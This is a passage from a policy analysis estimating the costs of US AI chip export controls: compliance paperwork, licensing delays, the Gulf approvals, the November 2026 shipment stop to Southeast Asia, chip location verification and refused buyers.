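These figures are low partly because BIS uses one average for a form that all kinds of exporters fill in. Half an hour may be reasonable for a company that sends the same valve to the same refinery every year. But the law on federal paperwork defines burden to include searching for data and setting up systems, so half an hour is too short for a new cloud company with four layers of owners. The calculation also leaves out other costs, such as legal advice about whether a sale is allowed.

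The table gives an illustrative estimate for the Malaysian order. The hours are assumptions, and a company with time sheets should use its own hours instead.

| Task for one order of 50 servers | Assumed staff hours |
|---|---|
| Confirm the classification | 1 |
| Trace the buyer's owners | 12 |
| Resolve warning signs, including one site visit | 24 |
| Obtain and check the end-use statement | 4 |
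| Prepare the application and answer questions about it | 16 |
| File the records | 1 |
| **Total** | **58** |

At $100 an hour, the staff time costs $5,800. Outside lawyers (15 hours at $800 an hour) and $2,200 for travel bring the total to $20,000, about 400 times the value of the official half hour. That is only 0.1 percent of a $20 million order, but the same work would cost 2.5 percent of an $800,000 order for two servers.

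The official figures therefore probably leave out larger costs elsewhere. In the earlier example, separating one operator's customers cost $5 million, as much as the paperwork for 250 such orders. The figures also exclude the time managers spend deciding whether to keep a customer, and the risk of a penalty if a check goes wrong.

The chip industry has been asking BIS for years to count the costs of its rules more broadly. In *SIA Comments to BIS on October 2022 IFR* (2024), the Semiconductor Industry Association asked the agency to consider the harm from "regulatory complexity, uncertainty, and burden" when it designs rules. The association's members would gain from lighter rules, but the request is reasonable, and they could help by publishing their compliance costs.

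### Why fixed costs weigh more on small firms

Whether a company sells ten servers or ten thousand, it needs someone who understands the rules, a subscription to an ownership database and a lawyer to consult. Suppose these cost $1 million a year.

| | Small distributor | Large server maker |
|---|---|---|
| Servers sold per year | 200 | 20,000 |
| Compliance budget | $1 million | $1 million |
| Cost per server | $5,000 | $50 |
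| Share of a $400,000 price | 1.25 percent | 0.0125 percent |
| Share of a 5 percent gross margin ($20,000) | 25 percent | 0.25 percent |

The compliance expense takes a quarter of the small distributor's gross margin but is negligible for the large company. The table's hundredfold gap in cost per server overstates the small firm's disadvantage, because it assumes equal budgets, and a company with more customers and branches has more to check. A small firm may also know its few customers personally, or it can pay an outside screening service instead of hiring staff. But even if the large company spent ten times as much, its cost per server would be $500, a tenth of the distributor's.

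BIS did not analyze how its chip rules of January 2025 and January 2026 would affect small businesses. US agencies normally have to do this analysis when the law requires them to propose a rule for public comment first, but export controls are exempt from that requirement.

The January 2025 rule also shows how approval lists can favor established companies. BIS named 33 approved chip designers, including Nvidia, Apple and Boeing, whose designs were exempt from the new presumption that an advanced chip is a controlled AI chip. Smaller designers could get similar treatment for a time if they came from Taiwan or certain friendly countries and gave their foundry information to pass on to BIS. After April 13, 2026, they also had to apply for approval, and their temporary status ended 180 days after they applied. A start-up could therefore lose its status because BIS was slow to decide, a risk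 the listed companies did not face because they did not need to apply.

Validated end user status has a similar effect among cloud builders. BIS opened this program to data centers in 2024. Applicants had to describe their customers and their physical and computer security, and accept visits by US officials. Approved data centers could then receive chips without a license for each shipment. If meeting the terms costs $1 million a year and each license costs $20,000 in paperwork, the status pays for itself at 50 orders a year. A large cloud company may reach that number, but a local one with three orders a year will not. Avoiding delays could make the status worthwhile at fewer orders, though the entry cost would still be harder for a small operator to afford.

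The terms have also changed before anyone could benefit from meeting them. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) lists updated authorizations under the AI Diffusion Rule, with basic security obligations due on January 15, 2026. BIS gave up enforcing the rule eight months before that deadline. An operator that had already begun rebuilding its security to comply would have wasted some of the money it spent, and will probably be slower to prepare for the next rule.

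Ownership rules can reach companies with no compliance staff. Parker Poe's *New Affiliates Rule Expands Export Control Risks* (2026) notes that the Affiliates Rule would require agricultural exporters to do basic ownership checks, even for commodities that are not on any control list. A grain trader would need some of the same databases as a seller of AI servers. Because BIS has suspended the rule, this cost should be counted in a separate scenario.

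### How the exclusion favors American cloud companies

In the five countries, the November 2026 rule also puts some companies at a disadvantage regardless of their size. NTT of Japan, one of the world's largest telecommunications companies, does not qualify for the exclusion, but an American start-up with one data hall in Johor does.

Selling to a Malaysian or Japanese buyer takes a little more paperwork than selling to an American one. In both cases the seller checks ownership and tenants and sends a report, but for the foreign buyer it also prepares an application and answers questions from officials. In the example above, leaving out the 16 hours for the application and most of the outside legal work would save perhaps $10,000 on a $20 million order.

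The uncertainty over licenses matters more. If a bank in Kuala Lumpur asks an American and a Malaysian cloud company for 500 chips by June, the American company can promise a date that depends only on the factory. The Malaysian company's date also depends on getting a license, so the bank may well choose the American offer. A seller with too few servers for both companies has the same reason to favor the American one. Over several years, local firms could lose customers even if BIS refuses no applications.

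The exclusion has a security rationale. US courts and investigators can easily reach an American parent company, which also has a large domestic business to lose if it breaks the rules. The exclusion also reduces the compliance burden, since sellers would otherwise have to apply for licenses for every Microsoft or Amazon data hall in the region. But the location of a company's headquarters is a crude measure of its trustworthiness. A local bank or telecommunications company with known owners and a long record may be a smaller risk than an American company founded last year.

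Local companies can still earn money by renting buildings to American clouds, which import their own servers. It is less clear whether a Malaysian company could own the servers and use the exclusion because its tenant is American. According to Morrison Foerster, the exclusion covers qualifying American "ultimate consignees or end users". A tenant might count as an end user in ordinary speech, but a careful seller would ask BIS before relying on that. If BIS says no, the rule pushes Malaysian firms away from running clouds and toward owning land and power connections, which is usually a less profitable business.

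### Why sellers turn away lawful customers

A seller that has done all its checks may still be unsure about a customer, and whether it goes ahead with the sale then depends on what it could lose.

If the seller of the $20 million order makes a 5 percent profit, it earns $1 million. The maximum civil penalty for an export violation can be twice the value of the transaction, or $40 million here. A seller that expected to pay the full penalty whenever a buyer turned out to be a smuggler would find the sale worth making only if the chance of the buyer being a smuggler were below 1 in 41, or about 2.4 percent. At a 3 percent chance, the seller would refuse the order, even though 97 of 100 such buyers would be honest.

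BIS doesn't catch every violation, and it rarely has reason to impose the maximum on a company that checked carefully. If the seller expected the full penalty in only one of five bad sales, it could tolerate a risk of about 12 percent. Morgan Lewis' *Red Flags Rising Episode on Chip Exports to Global Data Centers* (2026) mentions pending legislation in Congress that would quadruple maximum fines. If the $40 million in the example became $160 million and the seller expected the full penalty in every bad sale, the acceptable risk would fall to about 0.6 percent.

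Sellers become even stricter during chip shortages, because they lose little by refusing a buyer they have doubts about when another is waiting. Refusals will therefore probably rise when chips are scarce, even if the rules and the customers stay the same.

Foreign companies face a risk that is harder to include in such a calculation. BIS can place a company on the Entity List, its main trade blacklist, for acting against US security interests, even if the company has broken no US law. Crowell & Moring's *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* compares this threat to a "secondary sanction", a penalty for foreigners who deal with someone the US wants to isolate. A Singapore distributor that depends on American chips could lose its entire business, so it has reason to avoid customers that a large American server maker might accept.

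It's also hard for a company to know when it has checked enough. Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* interprets the May 2025 guidance as preparation for more cases based on what a company should have recognized as highly probable, and includes data center providers among the companies at risk. In *Mind the Gap*, an article for the think tank CSIS, Powers (2026) describes a Commerce Department that emphasizes enforcement while engaging less with industry. That combination encourages companies to refuse sales, because going ahead is risky when they can't get a quick answer from an official.

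Law firms have a financial interest in this too, because worried clients buy more advice. Their alerts are good evidence of what sellers hear from their lawyers, but weaker evidence of how often BIS will punish an honest mistake.

Morrison Foerster thinks BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments are open to dispute, so operators that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions also can't be sure that BIS will treat their old contracts as lawful.

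Operators with large Chinese tenants need a license by February 17, 2027 to keep serving them, but an application has to describe the existing arrangement. That description might give BIS evidence for a case about past conduct. In *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, Greenberg Traurig saw a similar problem in the May 2026 guidance, which referred companies to the procedure for disclosing their own violations. The firm thought BIS might expect exporters to review old transactions.

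Such a review could cost more than the application. If an operator has 40 past contracts and its lawyers spend 20 hours on each at $800 an hour, the review costs $640,000. Some operators may end the tenancy instead of applying. An estimator should record the review as a one-time cost of the rule change, separate from the yearly cost of screening new customers.

### The dispute over location verification

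If sellers could see where their chips were after delivery, they might need to rely less on suspicion beforehand. The Chip Security Act, one of three chip security bills that the Senate may include in its defense bill, would require some way of locating chips after delivery. The chip industry says the requirement may be impossible to meet, while one of the bill's supporters in Congress says Nvidia has privately admitted that it could comply.

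Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarizes MIT Technology Review's reporting on whether chip tracking is feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that of course they could track the chips. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account.

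Foster and the association could both be telling the truth. Foster was describing what one company with a large engineering staff could build, while the association speaks for many companies and may have been thinking of smaller ones or of tight deadlines. It also matters which method they meant, because the bill as drafted would allow facility inspections, company attestations or signals from the chip. Inspections and attestations are plainly feasible, since companies already use both, so the serious technical doubts can only concern signals from the chip.

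A server in a known place can check roughly where a chip is by timing its reply to a message. The server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server measures how long the answer takes. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets the answer within 10 milliseconds, the signal has traveled at most 2,000 kilometers there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometers away. That rules out the Chinese island of Hainan, which is about 2,000 kilometers from Singapore.

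A slow answer proves much less, because the chip may have moved to China or the data center may have a congested connection. Lawful operators with poor networks would therefore cause most of the false alarms. Banks and government agencies also keep some machines off the internet, and only inspections or attestations would work for those machines.

The running cost is probably small. Suppose a company monitors one million chips, 0.1 percent of them fail a check each month, and each failure takes two hours to resolve. That makes 24,000 hours of work a year. At $100 an hour, it would cost $2.4 million a year, or $2.40 per chip, and each chip costs about $50,000. Inspection costs depend more on the number of sites than on the number of chips. A $20,000 visit costs $100 per server at a site with 200 servers but only $1 at one with 20,000, so a rule that relied on inspections would again cost small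 operators more per server. These estimates exclude the cost of developing the system, which nobody has published.

Security is a better objection than cost. Customers fear that a channel for checking a chip's location could also let in intruders or show the US government too much. In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had any and argued publicly that backdoors and remote "kill switches" would help hackers. This objection is strongest against a switch that can turn a chip off. A system that only answers a timing message gives an attacker less to exploit, although any new software can have flaws.

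Nvidia has since moved toward tracking chips with Fleet Intelligence, a tool it announced in December 2025 that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip is in, but would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling. A voluntary tool is of limited use against smuggling because smugglers won't install it. Still, its existence makes a blanket claim that tracking is infeasible harder to defend.

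Foster also plans a stricter bill that would require a license to operate advanced chips. A system would verify the license before a chip could connect. This would be a much larger burden than a location check. If the system failed or an attacker disabled it, a hospital or bank with legal chips could lose its computing power. The estimated cost of the Chip Security Act therefore does not apply to this bill.

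Companies that sell verification technology say it would speed up chip sales, because officials could approve buyers more readily if they could later confirm where the chips were. These companies would profit from a mandate, but their argument is sensible. If BIS accepted a location signal in place of a site visit, the Malaysian order might need 20 fewer hours of staff time and perhaps a shorter review. But if BIS required the signal in addition to existing checks, sellers would have one more task. Tenant screening would still be needed in either case.

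## Measuring delayed and lost sales in friendly markets

The paperwork for the $20 million Malaysian order costs about $20,000. Waiting for a decision can cost far more, because the builder earns no rent on the servers until they arrive but keeps paying for the hall and the reserved electricity. That loss depends mainly on how long BIS takes and whether the data center was ready for the servers.

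### The path of an application

Under *Part 750*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulation on processing applications, the processing time starts when BIS registers an application in its electronic system. BIS can decide the application alone or refer it to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. If the agencies disagree, the application moves up through a series of committees.

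| Stage | Days allowed |
|---|---|
| BIS checks the application and decides it or refers it | 9 |
| Other agencies recommend approval or denial | 30 |
| If they disagree, the chair of the Operating Committee decides | 14 |
| A dissenting agency may appeal | 5 |
| The Advisory Committee on Export Policy votes | 11 |
| A dissenting agency may appeal again | 5 |
| The Export Administration Review Board, chaired by the Commerce Secretary, votes | 11 |
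| A dissenting agency may appeal to the President | 5 |
| **Total** | **90** |

An application that nobody disputes should therefore take about 39 days, and a fully disputed one should reach the President by day 90. The wait can be longer without breaking the rule, because the clock stops while BIS waits for answers from the applicant, assurances from a foreign government or a check on the buyer abroad. BIS made only 54 such checks before shipment in fiscal 2025, so they have caused little of the delay. They could cause more if officials decide to visit every unfamiliar data center in the five newly listed countries.

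If another agency gives no recommendation within 30 days, BIS can treat it as having no objection. The regulation has no such default for BIS, so an applicant whose case has passed day 90 still can't ship. In 2026 two members of Congress, Gregory Meeks and Darrell Issa, introduced a bill that would direct BIS to decide within 90 days, report more to Congress and undergo an audit (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, *Meeks, Issa Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Address Historic Backlog*). Since the 90-day limit already exists, the reporting and the audit would probably do more to reduce delays than the deadline.

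### How long exporters wait

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took an average of 62 days to process a license application in 2025 and 60 days in 2024, according to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*. In fiscal 2023 the average was 38 days, almost exactly the time an undisputed case takes. BIS processed about 30,500 applications in 2025, down from nearly 38,000 in fiscal 2023, and says a 43-day government shutdown slowed its work.

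Exporters report much longer waits. CSIS surveyed 31 technology exporters between January and March 2026 for *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*. Of those who gave a figure, 56 percent reported average reviews of more than 180 days, a third reported averages of 300 days or more, and only 22 percent reported averages within the legal limit. In *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*, Zheng (2026) surveyed 31 members of the US-China Business Council in July and found that 31 percent had licenses pending for one to two years.

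Both sets of figures can be right, because BIS's average covers only the applications it has finished and leaves out those still pending. Suppose 100 companies apply, and BIS decides 90 cases in 50 days each but holds the other ten for a year. The official average stays at 50 days until BIS releases those ten, when it jumps to about 82. The average can therefore stay low while a backlog grows, and will rise for a while when the agency clears it.

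The surveys also have weaknesses. CSIS distributed its questionnaire through three industry associations, and companies with bad experiences had more reason to reply. About two-thirds of respondents were in the semiconductor industry, while the official average covers everything from valves to firearms. Most respondents also sell to China, where reviews are slowest. The survey's most useful figure for friendly markets is the median of 135 days among exporters that did not list China as a primary market, but it is based on only seven companies. The median among exporters that did list China was 210 days.

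In data the Semiconductor Industry Association collected from its members, licenses for chips going to allies such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom took 76 days on average in the first half of 2025, according to *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg investigation republished by TTNews. A person familiar with the Bureau of Industry and Security told Bloomberg that chips for allied countries need a license only if they could be used in missiles or if the buyer is on a blacklist. If so, the 76-day average covers unusually sensitive orders and might overstate the wait for an ordinary buyer, such as a Malaysian bank. For now, anyone estimating delayed sales could assume a wait of 62 to 135 days for a buyer in a friendly country and test the result against a bad case of 300 days.

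Export licensing slowed soon after the change of administration. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Bombarded With Questions, Export Licensing Backlog Amid Policy Review* (2025) reported in February that applications were on hold, and Bloomberg later found that the pause had lasted months. By January 2026, processing times were at their highest in more than 30 years, according to Timura and Toussaint's *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* (2026).

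The delays stem partly from staff losses and partly from how senior officials review cases. Nearly a fifth of the 218 people in the unit that handles licenses have left, including at least 15 licensing officers. Current and former employees told NPR that Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler was personally screening all applications because he feared a wrong decision (*The White House's preferred economic tools are hitting snags*, Michigan Public, 2026). Bloomberg's contact at the bureau denied that closer control had caused a backlog, and attributed the fall in processed licenses to the shutdown and a 15 percent drop in applications. Fewer applications would explain why the bureau processed fewer licenses, but they should have shortened the wait.

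Forecasts of licensing delays depend on the cause of the delays. If the November 2026 rule brought 1,000 more applications a year, BIS's volume would grow by only about 3 percent, which a normally staffed agency could absorb. But the wait could grow by much more than 3 percent if every new application has to go through the same senior official and describes a data center's owners and tenants. BIS received a 23 percent budget increase for 2026, but most of it pays for enforcement staff.

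Delays lead to lost sales. In the CSIS survey, 54 percent of respondents had lost business or contracts because of delays, 42 percent had paid to hold inventory, and 12 percent had paid late penalties. Zheng's respondents reported larger losses, with 36 percent losing at least tens of millions of dollars, but they were describing trade with China, so most of those losses come from the restrictions themselves.

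### The Gulf approvals

Buyers in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have needed licenses for advanced chips since 2023, so their experience is the longest record of how licensing works for friendly governments with large AI plans.

During President Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025, Nvidia announced that it would sell 18,000 GB300 chips, the large-rack version of its B300, to Humain, a new Saudi state-backed AI company. The United States and the UAE announced a five-gigawatt data center campus in Abu Dhabi that the Emirati company G42 would build. Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. The United States approved chip exports later and in smaller amounts.

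| Date | Buyer | What the United States allowed |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Microsoft, for its data centers in the UAE | Chips equal to 60,400 of Nvidia's older A100s |
| November 19, 2025 | G42 | Chips equal to up to 35,000 GB300s |
| November 19, 2025 | Humain | Chips equal to up to 35,000 GB300s |
| By July 2026 | G42 | Purchases without a license, according to Senator Elizabeth Warren |

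The table counts chips in different units. An A100 has a TPP of 4,992, about a twelfth of a B300's, so Microsoft's 60,400 A100s equal only about 5,000 of the chips that G42 and Humain may buy in total TPP. At $50,000 per chip, each of the two November approvals covers up to $1.75 billion of hardware. G42's 35,000 chips are about a third of the 100,000 a year that the preliminary agreement would have given it.

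The last entry comes from a 2026 letter to the Commerce Department from Warren, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee. She wrote that BIS had changed the UAE's status in the regulations and that G42 no longer needed licenses, which she considered dangerous. Because the November 2026 rule restored some country-group requirements, a seller has to check which group the UAE is in now.

Diversion enforcement does not explain all of the six months between the May announcements and the November approvals. Tom's Hardware's *US export control agency has lost nearly a fifth of its licensing* reports that the 2025 permissions for Nvidia and its smaller rival Cerebras required the Gulf buyers to match their purchases dollar for dollar with investment in the United States. Officials had to negotiate each case individually. Bargaining over investment was a matter of trade policy and would have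 taken time even if nobody had ever smuggled a chip. Only the time spent on security terms belongs in this estimate, and it is hard to separate because the two negotiations took place at the same time.

The buildings were not ready either. The first 200 megawatts of the Abu Dhabi campus were due in 2026, so chips delivered there in summer 2025 would have sat unused. The cost of a delay starts when the data center could have used the servers, which may be long after the buyer signs the contract.

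An approval also sets only the maximum that can be shipped. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that BIS had marked all those approvals "Approved, not shipped" in records that a House committee released in November 2026, and that Nvidia said it had stopped sending H200 chips to China although it held some licenses. Approvals can exceed deliveries in the Gulf too. Microsoft said in November 2025 that earlier licenses had let it accumulate the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the UAE, which by TPP is about 1,800 B300s, or 25 full racks. Counting the 500,000 chips a year as sales would have greatly overstated actual sales.

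Two wealthy Gulf governments waited about half a year for their first large approvals, even with direct access to the American president. The November 2026 rule did not cause this delay, but the delay is a warning for Southeast Asia.

### The November 2026 shipment stop

In Southeast Asia, the market reacted before BIS had published anything. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, was under investigation over suspected chip diversion.

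Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, reported on November 13 that YTL Power, the parent of one of Nvidia's Malaysian cloud partners, had lost RM5.5 billion (about $1.3 billion) of market value in a week. Investors were trying to find out how much of its capacity Megaspeed rented. Bankers told Teoh that about half of all financing deals for planned Malaysian data centers had stalled and that they expected delays of up to six months, until Washington made its position clear.

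BIS announced its rule on November 16. The next day, shares in MN Holdings and Critical Holdings, two contractors that fit out data centers, each fell by as much as 19 percent. EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026) reports that these were the day's lows, not closing prices. On November 24, the United States put Megaspeed and six related companies on its trade blacklist.

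Two days later the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Dell and Super Micro told buyers there that Nvidia would not let their orders ship. *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026), a Reuters summary in The Straits Times, described it as unclear whether the stop was temporary while the companies worked through the new requirements. EconoTimes' *Nvidia asks partners to hold server shipments to Southeast Asia* (2026) described the hold as still in place on November 28.

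For many buyers, the law required the stop, because Malaysian-owned data centers now needed a license and hardly anyone could have obtained one within a week. Any overreaction would be in orders the rule did not restrict, such as servers for American-owned data centers in Johor or shipments already in transit that qualified for the 30-day grace period. News accounts do not separate these orders from the rest. If Nvidia held them back too, those delayed or lost sales are a side effect of the rule and should be counted separately.

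Cloud companies with Chinese tenants need a license by February 17, and an executive at one of them told the Financial Times that nobody knew how to apply. TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026) repeats that complaint and also reports on Aolani's project for ByteDance. Two people familiar with the project said some of its bankers had stopped issuing about $500 million of credit.

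Aolani loses the profit it would have made with the borrowed $500 million, plus whatever it has already spent on the project. The $500 million itself is not lost, because the banks still have it and will lend it to someone else. Since the tenant was to be ByteDance, most of Aolani's loss should be counted as an intended effect of the policy.

Adding a fall in share prices to an estimate of lost rent counts the same loss twice, because shares fall when investors expect lower future profits. YTL Power's drop and the stalled loans came before the rule, partly because of Megaspeed and partly because lenders saw new controls coming. A comparison that starts on November 19 misses the effect of lenders' expectations, while one that starts on November 6 wrongly attributes the effects of the Megaspeed scandal to the rule. Nvidia's shares had fallen 22 percent over nine trading days by November 19,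 for the same mixture of reasons.

### How much Malaysian investment is exposed

Malaysia had attracted nearly $100 billion of data center investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). In the first nine months of 2026, the government approved another RM123.5 billion across 86 data center and cloud projects, more than a third of all approved investment in the country. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) gives this amount as 38.9 billion Singapore dollars, or about US$30 billion.

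Approvals had already slowed. Teoh gives RM95.8 billion for the first half of the year, which leaves RM27.7 billion for the third quarter if both figures use the same definition. That is about 42 percent below the average of the previous two quarters. An analyst who compares early 2027 with the first half of 2026 would attribute to the rule a slowdown that began before it existed. The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) notes that the industry was facing questions about financing and returns before the restrictions.

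Much of the planned capacity may never have been certain to be built. Malaysia's 117 data centers have a combined maximum power demand of 23,500 megawatts, while Teoh puts the industry's capacity at 1,400 megawatts. A former project manager told Mustaffa that operators sign for large amounts of electricity early to lock in the price, and that half of that power may be set aside for Chinese clients. The manager also thought that up to half of the signed future capacity in Southeast Asia might not be built because of the new rules. This is one anonymous opinion, though it fits the industry's estimate that about half of Malaysia's existing capacity serves the Chinese market.

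The projects have to be separated by tenant and owner before anyone can assign a cost to them.

| Malaysian project | Likely effect | Where to count it |
|---|---|---|
| Leased mainly to Chinese AI labs | Loses its tenant or its loan unless BIS grants a license | Intended effect of the policy |
| Leased to a Chinese social media or shopping company for recommendations, non-American owner | Keeps the tenant, but waits for new servers | Cost of enforcement |
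| Local or Western tenants, non-American owner | Waits for new servers | Cost of enforcement |
| American owner, no large Chinese tenant | No legal wait, but suppliers may hold shipments anyway | Overreaction by sellers |

Suppose half of the $30 billion depended on Chinese labs. Investors could put that $15 billion elsewhere, so their loss would be the difference in returns. If the money would have earned three percentage points a year more in Malaysia than in its next best use, they would lose $450 million a year. Malaysia would also lose construction work and tax revenue, though other tenants would take some of the buildings.

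Investors have so far become choosier but have not left. A property consultant in Johor told Mustaffa that capital had become more selective, and that projects without a clear way to comply could struggle to find funding. Hashim (2026) reported in the newspaper Utusan Malaysia on December 6 that the chip restrictions had not weakened investors' commitment to the country, including in data centers (*Sekatan cip AS tidak jejaskan komitemen pelabur ke Malaysia*). That may well be true of land and buildings, which take years to plan. It is too early to tell whether it is true of servers, and investors can maintain a commitment at little cost until their next payment is due.

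### Why $104 billion booked in Singapore is the wrong figure

Nvidia booked $104 billion of revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, up 72 percent in a year. Nvidia recorded the sales there, but the servers usually went somewhere else. The subsidiary also carries some of the company's revenue from Taiwan and China, according to TechSpot. A twelfth of its annual revenue, almost $9 billion, is therefore not a reliable estimate of what each month of the shipment stop costs Nvidia.

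In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, customers billed in Singapore made up 18 percent of Nvidia's revenue, but shipments to Singapore made up less than 2 percent. Nvidia explained that many customers centralize their invoices there.

Electricity needs provide an independent check on whether the hardware stayed in Singapore and Malaysia. At $50,000 per chip, $104 billion would buy about 2.1 million chips. A B200 rack with 72 chips draws about 0.12 megawatts, so those chips would need about 3,500 megawatts before cooling. That is two and a half times Malaysia's data center capacity, and Singapore is a small island that has restricted new data centers for years, so most of the hardware must have gone elsewhere.

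A better starting point is the estimate that Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand will together import $80 billion of AI chips in 2026, or about $6.7 billion a month, because it covers goods that arrive. The estimator then has to subtract chips bought by American-owned companies and chips used by Chinese tenants.

### What a delay costs

For a single project, the cost of a delay is the rent that the cloud builder does not earn, minus the costs that it avoids because the servers are not there:

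Forgone rent = chips × hours of delay × share of time rented × price per hour

If 5,000 chips are delayed by six months (4,380 hours), and they would have been rented out 70 percent of the time at $3 per chip per hour, the forgone rent is 5,000 × 4,380 × 0.7 × $3, or about $46 million. The $3 price is an assumption, and an analyst with access to the builder's contracts should use the contract price instead.

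While the builder waits for its servers, it saves on electricity. With cooling, 5,000 chips would draw about 11 megawatts at full load, so six months of electricity would cost roughly $4 million at ten cents per kilowatt-hour and 80 percent average load. The builder also saves perhaps $1 million on staff and maintenance. If it pays for the $250 million of hardware only on delivery, it avoids $10 million of interest at 8 percent a year. It still has to pay the rent on the hall and the charge for reserved power, here $8 million.

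| Over six months | Servers arrive on time | Servers arrive six months late |
|---|---|---|
| Rental revenue | $46 million | $0 |
| Electricity | −$4 million | $0 |
| Staff and maintenance | −$1 million | $0 |
| Interest on the servers | −$10 million | $0 |
| Hall and reserved power | −$8 million | −$8 million |
| **Result before the cost of the hardware** | **$23 million** | **−$8 million** |

The delay costs the builder $31 million, the difference between the two results. That figure already includes the cost of the idle hall, because the forgone rent would have paid for it. Companies that complain about lost revenue and idle buildings sometimes add the two, which here would count the hall twice and give $39 million.

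If rent is $2 an hour, the forgone rent falls by a third, to about $31 million, but the avoided costs stay at $15 million, so the loss falls by half, to $16 million. In the original example, a builder that has already paid for the servers avoids no interest and loses $41 million. The builder may recover some of the loss later, since servers installed six months late can also retire six months late. Newer chips will have pushed rents down by then, and at $1 an hour the extra half year would bring in about $15 million, or $10 million after electricity and staff.

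Dividing $31 million by 182.5 days gives about $170,000 a day, which can be combined with the waiting times above.

| Extra wait | Based on | Cost for 5,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 38 days | BIS average in fiscal 2023 | $6 million |
| 62 days | BIS average in 2025 | $11 million |
| 135 days | Median of seven exporters not focused on China | $23 million |
| 300 days | Slow cases in the CSIS survey | $51 million |

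The order for 50 servers contains 400 chips, so each day of delay costs its buyer about $14,000. The paperwork costs $20,000 in total, about as much as a day and a half of delay. This buyer would therefore gain more from getting a decision one day sooner than from a reform that halved sellers' paperwork.

Licensing delays sales only by the time it adds to delivery. If the factory needs 120 days to build the servers and BIS takes 135 days to review an application filed when the buyer placed the order, the license adds 15 days, or $2.5 million for 5,000 chips. Buyers will learn to apply early, and 85 percent of the exporters in the CSIS survey already plan their sales around licensing delays. For the orders caught in November 2026, almost the entire wait is extra, because the servers were finished or nearly finished and nobody had applied for a license that had not been required. Delay costs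 will therefore be higher in the first months of the rule than in later years, and extrapolating from those months would overstate the annual cost.

### When another buyer is waiting

Defenders of strict enforcement reasonably object that estimates of lost sales overstate the harm to chipmakers when chips are sold out. A seller that can't ship to Malaysia ships to Texas instead, so the chipmaker loses almost nothing.

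Chips still appear to be scarce. BIS allows chip sales to China only if they don't leave American customers short, a condition that would make little sense if chips were plentiful. A Malaysian investment banker told Teoh that data center companies were still reporting more demand than supply.

The reply is convincing for a single order. If the 5,000 chips find another buyer within 30 days, the suppliers carry $250 million of stock for a month, which costs about $1.7 million at 8 percent interest. The builder that was refused the chips loses $31 million over six months. The case would hardly show up in a survey of American exporters, although it might bankrupt a Malaysian company.

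The reply weakens as more orders are blocked. Nvidia's reported China revenue and its share of the total imply sales of about $177 billion for the six months through July 2026, or $30 billion a month. Imports of $6.7 billion a month into Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand equal more than a fifth of that. Some of those chips come from other companies and some go to exempt American owners, so the blocked share of Nvidia's sales is smaller, perhaps a tenth. Other customers can probably absorb that much, but they need data center space and electricity, which can take longer to arrange than a purchase order. Until those are ready, Nvidia would have to store finished servers and might have to offer discounts.

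Local resellers are worse off than Nvidia. A distributor in Kuala Lumpur that sells only to Malaysian customers can't sell its stock to buyers in Texas instead, and it has to pay its staff while sales are delayed. Server makers may also need to rebuild machines they configured for a particular customer.

A country can lose less than its companies do. If an American cloud company takes the chips for its own data hall in Johor, Malaysia keeps the electricity sales and some of the jobs, and only the Malaysian builder loses. The worldwide loss may be close to zero, because the buyer in Texas may also have had an empty hall. Whether to count the $31 million therefore depends on whose losses are being estimated. A study of harm to allied AI projects should include all of it, while a study of harm to American industry should leave most of it out.

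Scarcity also lengthens the delay. If Nvidia sells a blocked order to someone else, the original buyer may have to rejoin the queue when its license arrives. If the license takes 135 days and requeuing adds 90, the buyer waits 225 days and loses $38 million instead of $23 million. Sellers could prevent this by reserving a later production slot for buyers with pending applications, but they have little reason to while other customers are offering to pay at once.

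## Estimating how many legitimate buyers are refused

A Malaysian cloud builder whose license takes 135 days eventually gets its servers, but some lawful buyers are refused altogether. Counting these buyers is harder than estimating the cost of a delay, because a refused sale leaves no chip to inspect, so nobody finds out whether the buyer would have diverted it.

### Five ways to lose an order

| What happens | Who decides | Where it shows up |
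|---|---|---|
| BIS denies the license | BIS and the other reviewing agencies | Denials |
| BIS returns the application without action, for example because information is missing | BIS | Returns |
| The applicant gives up after months of silence | The seller or the buyer | Withdrawals, if anywhere |
| The seller turns the buyer away | The seller | Nowhere |
| BIS designates the buyer's country, and sellers leave the market | BIS, then the sellers | Lower sales |

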